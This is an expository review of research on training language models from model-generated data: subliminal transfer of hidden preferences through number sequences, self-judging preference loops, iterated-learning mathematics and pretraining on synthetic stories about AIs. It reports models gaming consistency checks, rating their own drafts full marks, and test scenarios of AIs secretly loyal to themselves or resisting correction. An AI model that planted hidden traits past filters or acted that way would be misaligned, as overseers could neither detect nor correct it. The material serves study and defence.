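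They base their conclusion on how often two judges pick the same answer from the same pair. This is a better measure than how often each judge favours LLaMa2, since two judges can favour it equally often without choosing the same answers. Students trained on their own answers still agreed with their original versions more than 80% of the time, while training on another model's answers raised agreement with that model by 13% at most. The researchers expect that more data and longer training could move a student further from its base, in which case the base model's influence would slow the change rather than prevent it.

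The shift towards the writer's family may reflect a change in how well the students judge answers, rather than a taste for that family's answers. In all four cases, a student's agreement with people fell when it chose LLaMa2 answers more often and rose when it chose them less often. Mixtral generally wrote the better answers. Training on them may have made the students better judges, and training on LLaMa2's may have made them worse, moving their choices closer to an even split.

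Toxicity rose in five of six students, including ones trained on their own output. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on ordinary tasks had made the students forget earlier safety training. An audit would therefore be wrong to attribute every change in a student to the model that wrote its synthetic data.

### A preference hidden in numbers

A careful reader can notice that answers are long or cautious. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a kind of transfer that reading the data would not reveal, which they named subliminal learning. *Nature* published a later version of their work in 2026. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated and extended the main experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026).

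The teacher model, which writes the data, receives a hidden instruction such as "You love owls." It continues sequences of random numbers, and a program discards any reply that contains anything but numbers. A fresh copy of the same model, the student, trains on 10,000 of these replies without seeing the instruction. A control student trains on numbers from a teacher that had no such instruction. Cloud and colleagues then ask both students for their favourite animal. They also run versions that use computer code or written-out reasoning in place of numbers, and some in which the teacher is misaligned instead of told to love an animal.

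The reproduction confirmed the effect in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, where it was sometimes very large. After training on numbers from a teacher told to love Donald Trump, a student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Chess moves also carried preferences, though less strongly than numbers. The effect was smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Qwen also became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers meant to promote them.

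Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to distinguish the numbers generated by a teacher model that favored pandas from those generated by the control. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explained theoretically the case in which teacher and student start from the same weights. According to the summary in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), under suitable conditions, imitating the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's.

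The algebra is short for small changes and a squared-error loss. Suppose that acquiring the trait changed the teacher's weights by d. Its outputs on the number task then change by Gd, where the matrix G holds the effect of each weight on each output. The student starts from the old weights, and a small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes its weights in proportion to GᵀGd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

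dᵀ(GᵀGd) = ‖Gd‖².

A squared length cannot be negative, so if the trait affected the numbers at all, the student moves partly in the direction the teacher moved. If d was a small training step towards the trait, the student also moves towards the trait.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0. It prints their sum, and its liking for owls equals the first weight. Training the teacher to like owls raises its first weight to 1, so it prints 1. A student that starts as the same model is trained only on that number. Training raises both its weights to 0.5, which gives the right sum and half the teacher's liking for owls. If the student were instead a model that prints the second weight minus the first, the same data would move its first weight to −0.5 and produce a dislike of owls. So when the teacher and student are different models, the student's preference may not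 move toward the teacher's.

The algebra also shows that the teacher passes something on only if it differs from the student's starting point. If d is zero, nothing is transferred, though the student already has the base model's prior. The risk arises when, for example, a developer builds a reward model on a base model and trains it on labels from an assistant derived from the same base.

Most of the experiments use a teacher with a hidden instruction and unchanged weights, a case this argument does not strictly cover. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) help to explain this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction and that training gives the student a similar shift. When they removed the shift from the teacher but kept the instruction, training on its numbers no longer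 gave the student the preference.

Tang and colleagues showed with small Pythia models and larger OLMo models that a shared base is not strictly necessary. They trained students under many settings and counted the runs in which a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise among those runs |
|---|---|---|
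| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |

The medians leave out the runs with no clear transfer, so they overstate the typical effect between different models. In Pythia, the strongest transfers between different models also tended to come after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

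Skills can pass from teacher to student in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model that had learned to count letters and then answered ordinary instructions. In the most favourable set-up, training on those answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student with the same base model from about 27% to 60%. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

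### The same data under different training

Researchers disagreed for months about when subliminal learning occurs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found no transfer when they updated all of a student's weights. They concluded that the effect came from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the small trained correction used in the Llama and Gemma reward-model runs. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) largely resolved the dispute.

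Student models trained on the same 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher model differed in how strongly they picked up its preference. A student whose weights could all change named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while one trained with only the smallest possible low-rank correction did so 87% of the time. Full training also passed on the preference strongly when it used 500,000 sequences. For students with larger low-rank corrections, repeating 10,000 sequences 40 times had much less effect than adding new sequences.

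Penalties that keep a student's weights close to their starting values also strengthened the transfer, although developers use such penalties to limit side effects. Feng and colleagues suggest that a restricted student learns the hidden preference because it is a simple change that explains many sequences at once, whereas an unrestricted student can memorise a small set instead. More data makes memorising harder, so a developer who collects more labels from the same model may strengthen the hidden part of its influence.

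### When the model supplies only labels

A student can also acquire a trait from judgements on text it wrote. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A copy of the same model, acting as judge, scored each one with and without an instruction to love cats. The sequence with the highest likelihood under the instruction, relative to its likelihood without it, became the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest relative likelihood became the rejected answer.

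DPO training on these pairs raised the student's preference for cats by 5.5 points compared with a control. Swapping the labels lowered it by 7.9 points, so the labels carried the preference. In some cases a second round of writing, judging and training strengthened the preference, which would be amplification if the strengthening continued.

Comparing the two scores isolates the judge's bias more cleanly than a real labelling project would. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) instead used the judge's full score as the reward, in a common reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to each prompt. Of 48 combinations of model, judge, text type and animal pair, two failed a validity check and 17 showed clear transfer. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%, often with no detectable change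 in the student's answers. They detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

None of these experiments trained a separate reward model, though DPO's implicit reward comes close.

A model can pass on a trait without writing or labelling any data. In logit-linear selection, a model instructed to love owls only selects pairs from an existing preference data set, keeping those for which the instruction most increases its support for the answer already labelled better. Feng and colleagues found that students trained on the selected pairs mentioned owls more, including when the pairs came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. This is an extreme case of the data-selection route described at the start. The effect also crosses between models, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), so using a selecting model from another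 family is not a reliable defence.

### What a content filter can remove

Filtering works well for a trait that appears in the text and can be scored by a developer. Shimabucoro and colleagues used LLaMa2 to generate ten candidate answers to each prompt and kept the least toxic one. Training LLaMa2 on the selected answers reduced its worst-case toxicity score from 71.7 to 50.7, while training on randomly chosen candidates reduced it only to 68.1.

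Faint traces of a model's preferences are harder to filter out of its synthetic data. In experiments on "phantom transfer", a teacher told to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, answers ordinary instructions, and a judge that knows the preference removes every answer in which it detects a hint of it. Students trained on the remaining answers still pick up the preference, even when their base model differs from the teacher's. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found subtle signs of the preference in those answers, and that people and model judges could often identify these signs. A better filter might therefore remove many of them.

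Number sequences contain much less for a filter to detect. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's sequences with random draws that preserved only how often each number appeared. These still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. When the preference is transmitted through these frequencies, a filter that checks one example at a time can't catch it, because no single example contains it.

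*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing methods of preventing the transfer require the developer to know what the trait is. One method adds the hidden instruction to the training examples, which a developer cannot do if the labelling model's leaning is unknown. Examining the data set as a whole is more promising, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports recovering descriptions of hidden traits from selected preference data. Taking labels from a model with a different base also helps against the numerical kind of transfer, but it does not stop the transfer of visible conventions such as length or caution.

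These experiments measure what a student has picked up by the end of training on the teacher's data or scores. They do not then train the student on contrary human labels, so they cannot show whether acquiring the trait early makes it last. Wang and colleagues did combine their synthetic data with a large set of human-labelled tasks. GPT-3 scored 51.6 on unfamiliar tasks after training on both, compared with 49.5 after training on the human-labelled set alone, but these scores measure overlap with reference answers, which is little evidence about values.

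Subliminal preferences can also depend on the system prompt used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student that named wolves in 50% of its answers with that prompt and 13% without it, compared with a 9% baseline. An auditor who left out the prompt would have missed most of the effect.

In the two-weight model, human data about owls would correct the first weight directly, but data about anything that does not depend on that weight would not change it. If real models behave similarly, a hidden preference could persist despite many human labels because none of them addressed it. A developer who does not know the preference exists has no reason to collect labels that address it.

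## Models that judge their own answers, round after round

In preference bootstrapping, developers who run short of human preference labels train a judge on the labels they have and use it to label more pairs of answers. A model then trains on the new labels, and in some designs it becomes the judge for the next round. Once people stop contributing labels, the loop has no outside check on the judge.

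### Where the human labels stop

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, replaced human labels only for harmlessness. It began with an assistant already trained on human judgements of helpfulness. The assistant answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a written principle, rewrote them, and was then trained on the rewrites. In the next stage, a language model compared pairs of answers to harmful requests and chose the one that better fitted a principle. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* describes the 2022 constitution as a list of principles that the training process sampled from. Anthropic trained a reward model on the language model's harmlessness labels and human helpfulness labels, and kept it fixed while the assistant learned from its scores.

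Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants trained on human harmlessness labels, at a given level of helpfulness. But no person compared pairs of answers for harmlessness, so the judge had no human harmlessness labels to correct how it applied the principles. If it equated harmlessness with evasiveness, only the helpfulness labels could counteract that, and those mostly concerned ordinary requests.

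In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) trained a preference model on half of a human-labelled data set. For each new prompt, the language model wrote 64 answers and the preference model compared them in a tournament. The best and worst answers became a new preference pair (hence "West"). They then trained a second reward model on an even mixture of human-labelled and new pairs.

This raised accuracy on held-out human labels by up to about 2.3%, compared with about 1% from doubling the human data in earlier work. That compares a best case with a typical one, but in the paper's own tests, adding the new pairs also helped at least about as much as adding the unused half of the human labels. The gains were larger when the first judge was better.

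Pace and colleagues also prove that if the judge's predicted probability is never more than ε from the true one, then with enough candidates the chosen pair has the right label with probability at least 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.1, at least 80% of the labels are right. Given enough answers, there will be some pair on which people would almost always agree, and the judge must give that pair a probability of at least 1 − ε. The pair it chooses has a predicted probability at least as high, and the true probability for that pair is at most ε below the predicted one.

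The guarantee requires that the judge's probabilities never differ from people's by more than ε. If the judge is 95% sure about some kind of pair and people are 95% sure of the opposite, ε is 0.9 and the formula gives no guarantee. These errors also distort the training objective most, as Shen and colleagues' weighting formula showed.

Picking the best and worst answers can also exaggerate a minor fault in the judge. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an irrelevant bonus for length, which accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores. Assume that quality and length are independent and normally distributed. When this judge labels two random answers, it prefers the better one 85% of the time and the longer one 65% of the time. When it picks the best and worst of 64, the preferred answer is almost always better, but it is also longer about 95% of the time, so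 a student could reproduce nearly all of the labels by choosing the longer answer.

In West-of-N, the human half of the training mixture limits this to some extent, because it contains pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. The new pairs can't correct the judge, because the judge chose them.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the same model to write answers and judge them. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A model had written the scores and justifications in the judging examples, and the researchers kept those that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the current model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer from 0 to 5 three times. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair. DPO training on these pairs produced the model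 for the next round. The first of these rounds used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942, with no new human labels in either.

The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% after training on the human data to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Its agreement with human rankings also rose, from 78.7% of pairs to 80.4% and then 81.7%, although the new training data included no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that as a model gets better at following instructions, it also gets better at following the instruction to judge.

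That second result matters more for lock-in, because a judge that improves by itself could in principle outgrow a bad start, but the evidence for it is thin. With only 541 evaluation examples, chance could explain changes of one or two points. The share of top-scored answers that people had also ranked first rose from 41.5% to 44.3%, then fell to 43.2%, and the top-scored answers are the ones training rewards. The test answers were also written by people and came from the same collection as the human seed data, while in training the judge scored its own answers, which had become 2.3 times as long on average by the end. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may account for some of the higher win rate. Later rounds still did better in the researchers' own blind comparison on 50 prompts.

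The scoring instructions stayed the same in every round. An answer gets the fourth point if it is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective and well organised. If people preferred short, plain replies, the scores could not reveal it in any round. The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. Before any training on judging, the model's agreement with human rankings was 65.1% with the chosen scale and only 26.6% with another five-point scale.

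### Why a chain of learners settles at its prior

In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people redraw a picture from memory, each from the previous person's copy, and over the series an owl turned into a cat. Researchers call such a chain iterated learning. Chazelle and Wang (2016) write in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that after a while, learners "will be taught nothing they don't already know".

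Griffiths and Kalish proved a precise version in 2007. Every learner in the chain has the same prior p(θ) over hypotheses θ, such as how often people prefer a cautious answer. A learner sees data d from the previous learner, updates by Bayes' rule, draws one hypothesis from its posterior p(θ|d), and uses it to produce data for the next. The probability that a learner with hypothesis θ leads to a successor with hypothesis θ′ is

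T(θ′|θ) = Σ_d p(θ′|d) p(d|θ).

Suppose that the hypotheses of many parallel chains are currently distributed according to the prior. After one more round, the share with hypothesis θ′ is

Σ_θ T(θ′|θ) p(θ) = Σ_d p(θ′|d) Σ_θ p(d|θ) p(θ) = Σ_d p(θ′|d) p(d) = p(θ′).

The inner sum is the probability of the data, p(d), and averaging the posteriors weighted by p(d) gives back the prior. So once the chains match the prior, they stay that way. If any hypothesis can eventually lead to any other, the prior is the only distribution with this property, and the chains approach it from any starting point. This alternation between hypotheses and data is known as Gibbs sampling, which statisticians use to draw samples from complicated distributions.

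The result does not depend on what the world is like, because the influence of the first learner's data fades with each round, even if that data is accurate. Ren and colleagues extended the argument to language models in 2024. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), they proved that if a model learns from its prompt roughly as a Bayesian would, repeated training on its own output steadily amplifies the biases in its prior. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) points out that apparent drift is text slowly adapting to suit models instead of people.

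### A worked example, with and without real data

Let θ be the share of pairs on which people prefer the cautious answer, and let the true value be 0.4. Every learner has a Beta(8,2) prior, which counts as ten imaginary observations, eight of them favouring caution. A learner that sees k cautious choices out of ten has a posterior mean of (8 + k)/20. If the previous learner's value was p, the expected k is 10p, so the next expected value is

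(8 + 10p)/20 = 0.4 + 0.5p.

A chain that starts at the correct value of 0.4 therefore shows amplification, moving to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 and halving its distance from 0.8 each time.

If five of each round's ten observations are real, the expected k becomes 5p + 2, the next value is 0.5 + 0.25p, and the chain settles at 0.667. A single learner would reach the same figure from the prior and five real observations, (8 + 2)/(10 + 5). The five synthetic observations don't change the final value because they only repeat the learner's own estimate. As long as the developer discards the old data each round, the prior's influence remains however many rounds follow.

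Keeping the old data changes the outcome. In the last two columns of the table, each round still adds five real and five synthetic observations. In one column, the developer keeps all the real observations but only the latest synthetic ones, and in the other, the developer keeps all of both.

| Round | Synthetic only | Half real, old data discarded | Real data kept, synthetic replaced | All data kept |
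|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

If a developer keeps its old real data, the prior only delays the estimate's return towards 0.4. The delay is longer if the developer also keeps the old synthetic data. By round 100, all but the first of the four developers have collected 500 real observations, so the difference between 0.67 and 0.41 comes entirely from which data they kept.

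The size of each round affects how fast the chain drifts but not where it ends up. With 1,000 synthetic observations per round instead of ten, the same prior moves the chain only 1% of the remaining distance each time, so it takes about 70 rounds to cover half the original distance. Self-Rewarding Language Models stopped after three models. For a project that short, the theory is more useful for predicting the direction of drift than the endpoint.

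The proof also assumes that learners draw hypotheses at random from their posteriors. If they always take the most probable value, the same chain settles at the prior's peak of 0.875, which is above the prior's average of 0.8.

### Chains of real networks

Neural networks do not apply Bayes' rule, so whether they behave like these chains has to be tested. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with 300 generations of ten small networks, in which each generation learned the meanings of quantifiers from the one before. In most human languages, simple quantifiers are monotone. For example, if "at least three" is true of some number of things, it is also true of any larger number. Individual networks are biased towards learning such meanings. Chains that started from random meanings came to produce monotone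 ones, so repeated transmission magnified the bias.

Guo and colleagues ran the experiment with language models to study model collapse, the gradual decline of models trained on their own output, in which rare forms disappear and the text becomes more uniform. They used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B over ten generations. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages, and the next trained on them, starting from the same base model each time. Because of this restart, the design closely matches the theory, in which all learners share a prior.

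In LLaMA-2's English output, verb forms became steadily more regular, with a measure of regularity rising from 0.62 to 0.87. Rare irregular forms disappeared first, so "wringed" replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept only 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. A learned reward could lose unusual but legitimate preferences in the same way, though this experiment measured language and not values.

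The most distinctive result fits the worked example less well. Guo and colleagues measured how systematically sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. In the worked example, the average moves in only one direction, and Guo and colleagues say that the steady amplification proved by Ren and colleagues does not predict this rise and fall. They explain it by a tension between making language easy to learn, which at first organises it, and keeping it useful for communication, which nothing in the loop rewards.

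Some chains began instead from artificially regular text, with a starting score of 0.52, and ended at 0.33. That is close to the 0.31 of the ordinary chains, as one would expect if the starting point stops mattering. But the ordinary chains were still falling when the experiment ended after ten generations, so it does not show where they would settle. A stricter test would measure the base model's prior beforehand and check whether the chains settle there.

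The most useful result for anyone designing such a loop is that filtering by a larger model changed the final score. When that model scored the passages on whether they conveyed their content and only the top 70% were used for training, the score ended at 0.48, compared with 0.33 when a random 70% were kept. The larger model came from the same family as one of the models that wrote the passages, but a check with a judge from another family confirmed the effect. Outside judgement can therefore change where a chain ends up, at least for qualities that the judge measures well. Guo and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that model collapse does not occur if real data accumulates, which agrees with the table.

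### When the judge prefers its own work

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own text higher than others would. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how it changes when a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answers, without any change to its weights. The model kept only rewrites that it scored higher than the previous version.

Translations were scored from −25, the worst possible, to 0, which was perfect. A graduate student rated 50 translations from Yoruba by each of three models, before and after ten rounds. GPT-4 overrated its translations by an average of 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 by the end. Gemini's average rose from 9.6 to 17.6 points too high, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The student's scores showed no measurable improvement for any of the models. In one example about diabetic mice, GPT-4 gave its second rewrite a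 perfect 0, while the student gave it −11, the same score as the first attempt.

The growth does not by itself prove that the models favored their own style. Under the acceptance rule, the surviving version's score can only go up, and a rewrite that scores too high by chance is more likely to survive. Random scoring errors would therefore inflate the score even if the judge had no self-preference. The excess at the start might also be leniency towards any translation. A fair comparison would have each model score the others' translations as well. Inflated scores are still a problem, whatever their cause, for a developer whose loop trains on the winners. Xu and colleagues found that larger models and accurate outside feedback reduced the bias.

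Using a second model as judge helps less if the two models are related. In 2025 researchers used the term "preference leakage" for judges' tendency to favour student models trained on data from the judge itself or a close relative. The tests of reward models described earlier found a weaker form of this bias, in which reward models ranked their own base model's answers slightly higher. In a bootstrapping loop, the bias can mislead the developer at two points, because a related judge may choose the training pairs and another may then rate the resulting model as improved.

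Mathematics allows a cleaner test because the right answers are known. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes rewarding a model for consistency among its own answers to a problem, with no answer key. The model soon performed almost as well as one trained on correct answers, so self-judgement can work well while the model's common answers are mostly right. But *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* reports that a confidently wrong model may reward its mistake too generously and then learn it more firmly.

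A consistency check can make the training data worse. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, studied models that write their own mathematics problems. Invalid problems became more common from round to round, and keeping only problems with consistent answers raised the share of invalid ones further. A filter that compared wording also missed problems that were mathematically the same but phrased differently. Both checks tested something easier to measure than what the developer wanted, and the models' output shifted toward problems that passed the checks but did not meet the developer's goal.

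### Sixty runs from one starting model

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (October 2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on its own judgements many times and got 60 different results. If a shared prior determined everything, the training should have given much the same result each time.

Each run had 600 training steps on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. Most prompts were about the model itself, on topics such as its welfare or AI risk, and others posed moral dilemmas. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and, after each answer, chose a reward for it from 0 to 9. It was given no criteria for choosing. In half the runs, the model was told that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself, while in the others it was only asked for a score. The rating reply earned reward only for containing a valid number, so the training never directly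 rewarded high ratings.

Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5 and denied having feelings. After training, its behavior varied between runs. In some it claimed human-like feelings, and in others it professed love for the universe or became a Party loyalist. In still others it produced strings of hyphenated words or declared that its own draft deserved full marks. The identities it claimed ranged from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

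Zhong calls the work "mostly a toy project" and did not test most of the design choices separately, so it is unclear which of them the variety depends on. Many of the trained models answered "Yes" to almost any question, which inflates the number that seem to claim consciousness. Zhong also reports results with those models filtered out. Unlike ordinary preference training, the set-up used a very small model and a judge with no criteria, which has far more freedom than a judge with a five-point scale.

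Within each version of the follow-up question, the runs differed only in their random sampling, yet they diverged widely. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), helps explain why. It compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same prompt. In its standard form, it also divides by the spread of those rewards, so a small difference within a group can affect training as much as a large one. The untrained model's ratings carried little information: 42 of its 71 valid ratings in a test were 9s. Early on, the differences in reward between answers were probably often due to luck, and the model that learned from those answers then judged the next batch.

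*What am I, if not an AI?* reports more uniform results from training two larger models to stop describing themselves as language models, without specifying what they should be instead. In most runs, Mistral 7B described itself as a Catholic American woman. Llama 3.1 8B's personas varied more, but most were rural, working-class Americans. A fixed outside judge gave the rewards, so a model's early choices could not change the standard for later ones, and the base model's prior seems to have decided most of the outcome. The fixed judge is only one possible reason for the contrast with Zhong's results, because the models and prompts also differed.

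### Starting afresh or carrying on

The worked example can produce the same variety if learners carry their updates forward. In the chains above, every learner returned to the shared prior before seeing new data, as in Guo and colleagues' experiment. Zhong's model kept its updated weights from step to step, as did the later models in Self-Rewarding Language Models.

A learner starts with the Beta(8,2) prior. Each round, it draws a value from its current beliefs, generates ten observations from that value, and adds them to its data. Its estimate stays at 0.8 on average across runs. But the first ten observations carry as much weight as the whole prior, and each later batch counts for less, so each run gradually settles near the value its early draws led to. Probability theorists call this process a Pólya urn. Across many runs, the final values follow the original Beta(8,2) distribution. Nine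 in ten runs end between 0.57 and 0.96, and about one in fifty ends below 0.5, leaning the opposite way from the prior.

In this model, each run settles on a random value, and the prior determines how those values are spread across runs. A snapshot of 60 restarted chains would have the same spread, since their values also follow the prior in the long run. The two can be told apart only over time, because restarted chains keep changing while the others settle. Zhong saved each run's answers every 50 steps, which could be used to check whether the personas were still changing at the end.

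Always choosing the favourite can lead runs to different results even when each learner restarts. As in the counting example, the outcome depends on whether the estimate starts above or below one half. With the Beta(8,2) prior and ten labels a round, a chain that starts at 0.51 moves to 0.9 and stays there, while one that starts at 0.49 moves to 0.4. Because 0.4 is exactly the human figure, a developer who saw only the second chain might conclude that the method was safe.

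A learner that never restarts would also need more human data for a later correction. After 100 rounds it holds 1,010 observations, ten of them from its original prior, so moving its estimate halfway to the human value would take 1,010 human labels, compared with ten for a learner that restarts. The real figure may be far smaller, because neural networks do not store evidence as counts and the experiments on training order showed that later preference training can undo much of what came before. Going back to human labels after the self-judged rounds would have measured it, but neither Yuan and colleagues nor Zhong reported doing so.

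## Synthetic documents about AI behaviour in pretraining

In the self-judging loops, the prior came from the base model. Developers can also try to shape part of that prior by training the model on synthetic documents about how AI systems behave. Some add these documents throughout pretraining, and others add them during midtraining, a shorter stage between general pretraining and assistant training that uses selected documents.

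None of these experiments trained a separate reward model, so they bear on reward learning only indirectly. They measured how much of a deliberately planted prior remains in the language model itself after later training. The documents change the base model from which a reward model, an assistant or an AI judge may start. Reward models inherit some of their base model's values, so a change made this early could affect the reward.

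### Stories about good and bad AIs

Ordinary pretraining text contains a lot about AI going wrong, from science fiction to safety research. A model may learn from it that AIs are expected to misbehave, and then misbehave when told that it is an AI. The researcher Alex Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against what the model's developers and users intend. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) later tested the idea.

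Four models with 6.9 billion parameters each were trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One was trained on the unfiltered text. For another, a keyword filter replaced about 9% of the text, including most discussion of AI. The other two used the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots. In one model's documents, an AI in a high-stakes situation chose a misaligned action, and in the other's it chose an aligned one.

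The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designer AI's own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated documents about similar scenarios, roughly 2,800 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

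On the matched questions, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% with filtering, 51% with negative documents and 9% with positive ones. On the textbook questions, which had no documents of their own, the rate was 40% with unfiltered text, 22% with filtering, 40% with negative documents and 6% with positive ones. The positive documents therefore helped even on the textbook questions, while the negative ones had no effect there.

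All the models then received the same assistant training, which consisted of about 2 million example conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. The table gives misalignment rates on the matched questions when the prompt says the model is an AI. It includes extra runs in which the researchers added documents only near the end of pretraining.

| Synthetic documents | Before assistant training | After |
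|---|---|---|
| None, unfiltered text | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| None, AI discussion filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Negative, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Negative, midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Negative, after midtraining | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Positive, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Positive, midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Positive, after midtraining | 0.9% | 14.4% |

The benefit of positive documents lasted through assistant training, but this was a weak test, since a prior can easily survive later training on a different subject. The training barely changed the unfiltered model, which went from 45% to 41%. Tice and colleagues point out that the training's safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people, such as requests for toxic content, whereas the questions were about deception and power-seeking by the AI.

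The model that saw negative documents throughout ended with a misalignment rate of 27%, well below the model that saw none. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But the rate had already dropped early in midtraining, while the model was still seeing negative documents, and they have no clear explanation for that. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the team could not afford to repeat runs with different random seeds, so the results may be due to chance.

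### Content or timing

The positive documents may have worked because of what they said, whether or not they came early, since they described good answers to questions much like those in the test. To separate content from timing, a developer could train two models on the same documents the same number of times, showing them to one model throughout pretraining and to the other only at the end. Both models would then need identical later training, and each run would need repeating with several random seeds.

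The late runs in the table give partial evidence on how much starting early matters. They used about 500 million synthetic tokens, compared with 5.5 billion for the models that saw documents throughout. The model that saw positive documents after midtraining ended at 14%, against 12% for the one that saw them throughout, so starting early added little on these questions.

Positive documents had a larger immediate effect when they were added late, but more of that effect wore off. Adding them after midtraining brought the rate down to 1%, but it rose to 14% during assistant training. The rate for the model that had seen them throughout rose only from 9% to 12%. Recent learning may be easier to undo, though a rate near zero also can't fall much further.

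Content alone explains the results for the negative documents less well. One model saw these documents throughout training, and another saw them only in midtraining. Both had the same midtraining material, but the first had also seen 5 billion more tokens of negative documents earlier. It still ended up 20 points less misaligned.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran an experiment closer to the ideal control. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty and dignity. A language model then read about 10% of the pretraining documents, some flagged as harmful and some not, and wrote a first-person reflection on each. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text. To link them with the assistant, the researchers put a marker before each one that would later open the assistant's turn in conversations.

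The researchers trained one model on the reflections from the start of pretraining and another on them only in the final stage. In that stage, they included the original documents as context but did not train the model to predict them again. Both models therefore learned from the same tokens over the whole of pretraining. The researchers then trained both on the same 300,000 conversations, which they had rewritten to express the constitution's values.

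In the larger models, which had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens, the timing of the reflections affected the models' values. The researchers tested these models on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The model with early reflections chose the risky action about 19 percentage points less often than the model with late reflections. The model with late reflections did no better than a model with none. On questions about the constitution itself, early reflections raised accuracy from 55% to 67%, while late ones made little difference.

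Early reflections did not help with dilemmas about whether an AI should resist human changes to its behaviour or goals. The model without any reflections did best on these. They were one category of seven, but the result is a concern for a developer who plans to correct the model later.

Late reflections, however, protected the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help from a model, at least as well as early ones did. In a preliminary post, Minder, Jiao and colleagues had reported that early reflections gave stronger protection than late ones in a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Attacks on that model succeeded 1.7% of the time with early reflections, 63% less often than without reflections.

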